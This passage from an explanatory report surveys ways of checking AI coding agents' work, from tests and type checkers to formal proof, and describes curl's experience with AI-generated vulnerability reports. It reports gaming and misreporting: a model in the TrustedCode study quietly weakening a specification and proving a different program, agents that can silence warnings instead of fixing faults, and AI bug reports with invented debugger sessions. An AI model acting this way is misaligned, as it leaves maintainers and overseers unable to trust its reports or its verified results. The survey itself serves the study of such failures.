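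The documented case closest to 40,000 lines is HumanLayer's abandoned codebase, which is weak evidence about well-maintained programs or newer models. None of the projects described here had trouble at around 60,000 lines.

Several projects have passed all three thresholds. Cursor's browser did so while OrangeLoops was reporting its threshold, though the browser was poorly structured and the agents never cleared all its errors. Beads and the Genesis compiler are each more than twice the highest threshold, and Rašić's browser is four times that threshold. These successes have their own bias, because people are more likely to publish projects that worked. Most also had a reliable source of correct answers, which the programs OrangeLoops had in mind may have lacked. The projects still show that a fixed number of lines can't be a limit for agents in general, but a company extending its own undocumented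 product could run into trouble well before 400,000 lines.

Carlini gave the same task to successive Claude models, and his results are the best indication of how quickly such a limit can move. The earliest Opus 4 models could barely produce a working compiler. Opus 4.5 produced one that passed large test suites but couldn't compile any large real program. Opus 4.6, the next version, produced one that could compile Linux, but after that new changes began to break old features.

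## Ways to check code that do not rely on the explanation

The agents that extended the largest programs could check their work against a test suite or an existing program. Such checks can expose a fault even if the agent has misread the code that causes it, and catching more mistakes raises any limit on program size. These checks range from running a single line to proving a function correct for every input.

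### Running the code

A claim about behaviour predicts what will happen when the code runs. If `load_settings` builds a new dictionary on each call, changing one result can't affect the next. Three lines test this:

```python
settings = load_settings("FR")
settings["tax"] = 0
print(load_settings("FR")["tax"])
```

A fresh copy would give 0.2, but Python prints 0. The result doesn't depend on anyone noticing `@cache`.

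An experiment is useful only if its result would be different if the claim were false. The expression `load_settings("FR") == load_settings("FR")` is true whether or not both calls return the same dictionary, because `==` compares contents. `load_settings("FR") is load_settings("DE")` is false either way, because the cache keeps a separate dictionary for each country. Running either one could make an agent more confident in the false claim. An experiment can also do damage. The three lines above remove the tax from every later French sale in the same running program, so the agent should try them in a separate copy of the program.

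Running code once shows only how it behaves in that case. It can't establish that none of four hundred functions changes the settings, or why the developers added the cache. In a large program, even one run may require a database, test accounts and an outside service, so the effort of checking depends less on the number of lines than on how easily one part can run by itself.

### Tests and reference programs

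This test would have caught the fault in `charity_invoice`:

```python
def test_tax_after_charity_sale():
    charity_invoice(100, "FR")
    assert invoice(100, "FR") == 120
```

But someone has to think of making these two calls in this order. Four hundred functions that use the settings form 400 × 399 = 159,600 ordered pairs, far too many to write tests for one by one. Running each function once and checking that the settings are unchanged takes only 400 tests, though it would also flag `receipt_header`, whose change to the settings is harmless. An agent assuming that every function gets its own copy of the settings has no reason to write either kind of test.

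The expected result also has to come from somewhere other than the code under test. Suppose the agent runs `invoice(100, "FR")` after a charity sale, gets 100 and copies that number into a test. The test will pass as long as the fault remains and fail when somebody fixes it.

A reference program supplies the expected results, so a harness can try thousands of random inputs without anyone working out the answers. But the harness still has to try the right sequences. If every comparison restarts both programs and makes a single sale, ordinary invoices from the old and new versions of the shop will always match. Comparison also misses faults that both programs share, and it can't check a feature that only the new one has. As a program grows, both methods need more runs to cover its features, and it becomes harder to tell which part caused a failure.

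### Type checkers and call graphs

A type checker reads code without running it and reports operations that don't fit the declared kinds of values. If `ship` declares its orders as a list of whole numbers, the checker rejects `ship([4, "3"])` before any stock moves.

A type checker could also have caught the shop's tax fault. A programmer can declare that `load_settings` returns a `Mapping`, Python's type for a table that callers may read but not alter. The checker then flags the line in `charity_invoice` that sets the tax to zero and the line in `receipt_header` that writes the shop's name. If the declared type is `dict`, it flags neither. It also can't distinguish a price in cents from a price in euros if both are whole numbers. The computer does the checking, so the main work is writing good declarations. However, an agent can switch off a warning instead of fixing the fault.

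A call graph lists which functions call which. For `load_settings`, it would show the direct callers in all ninety files and the functions that reach it only through `invoice`, which a search for the name would miss. In a language like Python, it may leave out calls whose target is determined only when the program runs. It also shows which functions receive the dictionary but not which ones change it. To find those, a tool has to follow the dictionary from function to function, which takes more computing. By Rice's theorem, no tool can do this exactly for every program, so a tool's designers have to accept some missed faults, some false alarms or both.

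### Comparing documentation with the code

None of these checks examines the explanation itself. *DocPrism* (Xu, Wahab and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that looks for conflicts between a function and its documentation. A model that was simply asked to find inconsistencies flagged over 90% of functions, often because the documentation omitted some detail of the code. Telling the model to ignore such omissions hardly helped.

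DocPrism has the model fill in a form instead. The model summarises the documentation and the code, then answers three questions:

- Does the documentation promise something that the code doesn't do?
- Does it contradict the code?
- Does it leave something out?

Ordinary software then deletes the answers to the last question. On 1,991 functions from 20 popular projects in four programming languages, deleting them reduced the share of functions flagged to 17%. The researchers examined all 337 flagged functions and found a real conflict in 211 (63%). According to the documentation, one of these functions returned the highest index plus one, but the code returned the highest index.

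So at least 11% of these functions had documentation that conflicted with the code. An agent that trusts a project's documentation will sometimes start from a false claim, even if it makes no mistake of its own.

About half of the false alarms came from faulty reasoning by the model, and another third occurred because the model wasn't given the functions that the code called. DocPrism reads one function at a time. It could catch the false claim that `load_settings` builds a new dictionary on each call, because `@cache` is directly above the function. But if the documentation of `receipt_header` said that it changes only its own copy of the settings, DocPrism would not have the evidence against this, which is in another function.

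The tool took 22 seconds per function, and a person then needed 5 to 15 minutes for each one it flagged. For the whole collection, that comes to about 12 hours of computing and 28 to 84 hours of human work, and both grow with the number of functions. The tool found 71% of the functions with conflicts in a set of 52 that the researchers had labelled in advance, but only a handful had conflicts, so the share it misses is less certain. The main tests used Llama 3.1, an old model.

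Results on artificial examples can be misleading. On code that researchers had paired with documentation from a different version, 83% of the flags raised by an earlier tool, C4RLLaMA, were correct. On documentation as it appears in real projects, the tool flagged every function, and 8% of its flags were correct.

### Descriptions written by fixed rules

*Guiding Human Validation of LLM-Generated Code via Verifiable Literate Programming* (Yuan, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes another approach, which translates Python into structured English mostly by fixed rules. Conditions, loops and assignments appear in the English as they do in the code, and the model supplies only short phrases for things like library calls.

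To find out how much such descriptions reveal, the researchers collected about 200 bugs from each of two models, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7. Two programmers judged that the description showed the faulty behaviour for 82% of DeepSeek's bugs and 83% of Opus's. A reader would probably notice fewer, because the programmers also had the tests and error messages. Between 44% and 47% of the visible bugs came from gaps in the request, where the model had made a plausible choice that the user didn't want.

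Most of the other bugs involved details of Python, such as the side effects of a library call. The fault in `charity_invoice` might be equally hard to see, because "Set the tax in the settings to 0" describes the line accurately, but the reader also has to know that other functions share the settings.

The full system compares the description with the user's request and asks the user about likely mismatches. It raised pass@1 from 28.7–73.2% to 65.4–93.5%, depending on the model and benchmark. But in these tests, language models with access to a correct solution played the users.

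The system asks more questions about longer programs. With GPT-5.4, it asked about 9 questions per task on short programs and 86 on long financial ones, roughly one for every four lines in both cases. At that rate, it would ask about 2,500 questions about a program of 10,000 lines. With DeepSeek, it asked far fewer. For both models, more than half of the questions led to a change in the code.

### Requiring evidence for each claim

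When an agent can't run the code, a harness can still require it to show where each claim comes from. *Agentic Code Reasoning* (Ugare and Chandra, 2026) gave agents pairs of changes to the same program and asked whether both would pass the same tests. Some agents could reason freely, while others had to fill in a template that asked for what each change did, how every test would run, and a conclusion based on those steps.

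One pair of changes concerned two-digit years in Django. The first change called `format` on a number. An agent reasoning freely assumed that this was Python's built-in function and judged the changes equivalent. With the template, the agent searched for the definition and found that the file had its own `format`, which expects a date and fails on a number. Running the line would have exposed the error, but agents in the experiment couldn't run the project's code.

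The table shows the percentage of correct answers with and without the template. In the last two rows, an answer is correct if it finds all the faulty lines of a bug within five guesses.

| Task | Model | Free reasoning | Template |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| 170 difficult pairs of changes | Opus 4.5 | 78.2 | 88.8 |
| 200 pairs, each with a reference solution | Opus 4.5 | 87.0 | 93.0 |
| 200 pairs, each with a reference solution | Sonnet 4.5 | 84.5 | 91.5 |
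| Questions from RubberDuckBench | Opus 4.5 | 78.3 | 87.0 |
| Questions from RubberDuckBench | Sonnet 4.5 | 84.2 | 84.8 |
| Locating 90 bugs | Opus 4.5 | 43.3 | 47.8 |
| Locating 90 bugs | Sonnet 4.5 | 31.1 | 30.0 |

On the difficult pairs, the agent took 2.8 times as many steps with the template. Most of the accuracy gain came from pairs that were equivalent, where accuracy rose from 78.0% to 93.0%. For pairs that differed, it rose only from 78.6% to 82.9%, so the agent still missed about one difference in six. Missing a difference is the more dangerous mistake because it can let a faulty change through.

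The RubberDuckBench scores are less reliable because there are only 15 questions and models graded the answers. But the C++ question about missing keys, described earlier, shows how the template can help. When Opus reasoned freely, it treated a missing key as possible. With the template, it traced where the keys came from and found that none could be missing.

Ugare and Chandra's analysis of the errors contradicts their statement that the template prevents agents from skipping cases or making unsupported claims. The harness required evidence but didn't check it, and agents sometimes assumed what a function did without tracing it, guessed from a name when a library's code was unavailable, or noticed a difference and wrongly dismissed it. On one question, Opus carefully traced five functions but missed that later code already handled the problem, and it confidently gave a wrong answer.

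*Towards Verified Code Reasoning by LLMs* (2025) turns a model's explanation into formal claims and checks them against a graph of how the code's statements depend on each other. According to Ugare and Chandra, this caught some wrong judgments that two programs were equivalent.

Some claims have no evidence for or against them in the code. *From Faulty Claims to Incorrect Patches* (2026) counts a claim in an agent's reasoning as faulty only if it contradicts the task, the original code or outside knowledge, such as how a library works. By that standard, a wrong guess about why the developers added the cache may not count as faulty.

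### Formal proof

Unlike a test, which covers the inputs someone chose, a formal proof covers every input the specification allows. The specification states what must be true before and after a function runs. Software called a prover tries to show that the code can never violate it.

Suppose the specification for `ship` requires only that the stock never fall below zero. The function meets it, as shown earlier, even when called as `ship([-5])`. That call subtracts −5, which raises the stock from 10 to 15, and counts an order as shipped. The proof that `ship` meets its specification is valid, but it misses this error because the specification doesn't require orders to be positive.

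`charity_invoice` has the same problem. A prover can show that it always returns the price without tax, which is all that the agent's own test checked. The proof fails only if the specification also requires the function to leave the settings unchanged. Even then, the prover could miss a false explanation. If the specification of `load_settings` included the false claim that it returns a new dictionary, and the prover accepted this without checking the code of `load_settings`, it would wrongly approve `charity_invoice`.

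Proofs can also require much more work than the code. Verifying the seL4 operating-system kernel in the 2000s took around 200,000 lines of proof for about 8,700 lines of C. A less demanding method, bounded model checking, explores every run up to a chosen limit and returns an input that breaks the specification if it finds one. For `ship`, it might cover every list of up to five orders. Yuan and colleagues use bounded model checking to check the properties that users have approved.

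*TrustedCode* (Danial and Khan, 2026) tested whether a model could do the work that a formal proof requires. Claude Sonnet 4 translated ten small Python functions into WhyML, a language for the Why3 verification system, and wrote their specifications. When the prover rejected an attempt, the model received the error messages and could try again, up to ten attempts in all. It succeeded with nine functions, taking an average of 1.5 attempts for those with simple conditions and 4 for those with `for` loops. It failed only on bubble sort, a textbook sorting method.

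About half of the errors came from gaps in the model's knowledge of Why3, including references to libraries that don't exist. The prover caught those immediately, but it couldn't catch the model making its own task easier. When the model couldn't prove a complicated specification, it used the simplest one instead. For binary search, it couldn't get a version with decimal numbers accepted, so it switched to whole numbers and proved a different program from the original Python.

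These functions are tiny and Sonnet 4 is an old model, so the study is a poor guide to how large a program current agents could verify. But even a stronger model could prove that code matches a specification missing what the user wanted. Someone still has to read the specification, which may be almost as hard to judge as an explanation.

### Vulnerability reports to curl

curl is a widely used program for transferring data over the internet, with an estimated 30 billion installations. Its maintainers have to judge claims about their code from strangers, and in recent years many of these claims have come from AI. From 2019 curl paid rewards for reports of security vulnerabilities, which led to 87 confirmed vulnerabilities and over $100,000 in payments. The project's founder, Daniel Stenberg, tells what happened next in *The pressure* and earlier posts on the same blog. More than 15% of reports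 used to describe real vulnerabilities, but in 2025 the share fell below 5%.

*High volume AI vulnerability reports* (Stenberg, 2026) analyzes one of the false reports. The function it named as the cause did not exist, and the crash it described did not happen. The report also included what looked like experimental evidence, a session with a debugger (a tool for inspecting a running program), but the text of that session was invented.

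According to LWN, Stenberg first required reporters to declare whether they had used AI, but after three or four reports people stopped admitting it. Bans didn't work well either, because people could open new accounts. curl ended the rewards in January 2026.

Reports soon increased again, but this time most were accurate. By spring the share that described real vulnerabilities was back to about 15–16%, according to *High-Quality Chaos*, daily.dev's summary of another Stenberg post. In October, Stenberg (2026) wrote in *ignore the slop* that invented reports had practically disappeared since the spring, although every recent report had involved AI. Many reports now came with a reproducer, a program or set of steps that triggers the fault on the maintainer's computer.

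A reproducer lets maintainers see the fault without trusting the report. When curl fixed one of its worst vulnerabilities in years, Stenberg (2026, *A UAF turned RCE*) praised the report for including a complete software environment in which anyone could reproduce the fault. But models improved and the rewards for reports ended during the same period, so it's unclear how much of the improvement in reports came from reproducers.

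Reproducing a fault also doesn't settle whether it's a security problem. In November an Anthropic service that scans open-source projects sent curl 45 supposed vulnerabilities with reproducers. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, reports that the maintainers confirmed five, classed 36 as ordinary bugs and found that three weren't bugs. The last report was completely wrong, and the change it recommended would have introduced the vulnerability it warned about. So 41 of the 45 reports identified a real fault, but 36 of those faults weren't vulnerabilities. To tell the difference, a maintainer has to consider how people use the program and what an attacker could do, and running the faulty code doesn't show either.

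A scan that finds nothing is also weak evidence that code is secure. In August, two AI scanners, from Anthropic and OpenAI, reported no further vulnerabilities in curl. Within days another scanner found six, according to *AISLE Discovered Six curl CVEs After OpenAI and Anthropic Found Zero* (Fort, 2026), an account by the company that sells that scanner.

Checking the reports takes far longer than producing them. Stenberg estimates that each takes hours or days to assess, and that better reports take longer. His slides also quote Contrast Security, which sells security software, on a scan of a 1.8-million-line program. The scan cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. Reviewing them at half an hour each would have cost $128,000 in labour.

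### Whether explanations help people find errors

When no automatic check can settle a question, a person has to decide, often with an AI explanation available. Yuan and colleagues observed this in a small experiment with four professional programmers and four people with little programming experience. Each person worked on eight tasks that GPT-5.4 had initially failed, using each of four code review methods twice. One method used comments written by a model, and another used the descriptions written mostly by fixed rules.

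Participants rated the rule-based descriptions highest for finding problems, understanding the code and feeling confident about using it. On some complex tasks, they also reached a higher pass rate with these descriptions than with any of the faster methods. But Yuan and colleagues don't report whether participants felt more confident about correct programs than about faulty ones. If participants felt equally confident about both, the descriptions would have raised their confidence without helping them judge which programs to trust.

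A better test would give some readers a true explanation, others a false one and others only the code, then compare how many faults each group found. The false explanations would have to be as well written as the true ones, as GPT-4.1's guesses were in SWE-QA-Pro.

People who distrust AI don't necessarily check its work. In a 2026 survey by Sonar, 96% of developers said they didn't fully trust AI-generated code to work correctly. Sonar has a commercial interest in that result because it sells tools for checking code, and the figure doesn't measure how many developers look for errors or find any.

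Some curl contributors seem to pass on AI explanations without checking them. Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] October 24, 2026*, describes contributors who submit changes with long AI-generated explanations, and suspects that some don't understand what their agent produced. Maintainers then have to check both the code and the text. curl now asks people, in its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, to explain problems briefly in their own words. In October the project also limited each contributor to two open proposals at a time, whether or not they use AI.
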